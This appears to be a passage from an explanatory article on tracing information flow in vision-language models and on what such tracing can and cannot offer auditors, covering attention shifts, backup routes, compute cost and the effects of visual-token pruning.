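Some conflicts don't show up in attention weights. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found moved about a fifth of their attention from the image to the text when the question asked about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the heads kept attending to the image either way, but the information they extracted from it changed. A repair that only restores attention to the image would therefore do little in that model.

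### What a trace can offer to oversight

An auditor might want to know whether a model that reads medical scans relied on the scan itself or on a label printed in the corner. Tracing can help, but it requires access to the model's weights and internal activations. A customer who can only send pictures and receive answers can still reword the question, black out the label or submit an altered scan. These tests show whether the answer depends on the label, but not which route the information took through the model.

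The auditor also needs a contrasting input, and choosing one requires a suspicion about what influenced the answer. Comparing the scan with a copy without the label can reveal the label's influence, but not that of a ruler or hospital logo that appears in both. If the auditor finds no effect, they have ruled out only the difference they tested. Even if they find one, they may locate a few vectors that matter without learning everything those vectors contain.

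Backup routes can make a route the model uses look unused. If an auditor blocks the last position from the image and the answer stays the same, the model may still read the image directly when nothing is blocked, as Qwen3-VL-4B does when it names objects. Switching off suspect components has the same problem. After *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* zeroed every head it had identified, between 4% and 32% of the answers from memory still didn't switch to the visible colour, possibly because other parts of the model were supplying the same belief. An auditor should therefore combine a block with a swap of hidden states, and shouldn't treat an unchanged answer as proof that the model doesn't use the blocked route.

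Computing time limits when developers can use tracing. Liu, Zhong and colleagues needed 2 to 18 hours on a powerful graphics processor to patch 1,000 questions in one model. That is practical for testing a model before release or investigating a serious error, but not for checking every answer. The average over 1,000 questions also doesn't explain one particular answer, which has to be traced with its own contrasting picture.

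Visual-token pruning also makes debugging harder. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that two pruned versions of a picture can be about the same size and give similar accuracy but keep very different parts of the image. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't tell an auditor which parts the model had available for a given answer. The tokens that survive pruning may not be important either, since *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) found that in deep layers existing pruning methods do about as well as random deletion, or worse.

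Suppose the system that answered "Red" had deleted the strawberry's patches after layer 2. An auditor who reruns the full model will find the blue in those patches and may attribute the error to a prior belief, even though the deployed system had deleted that evidence. To repeat the original computation, the auditor needs the image, the exact prompt, the layer of each deletion, and the surviving tokens with their original position numbers. If the operator kept only the pruned model's stored states, the auditor can't examine the deleted patches, only the information that other positions had already taken from them.
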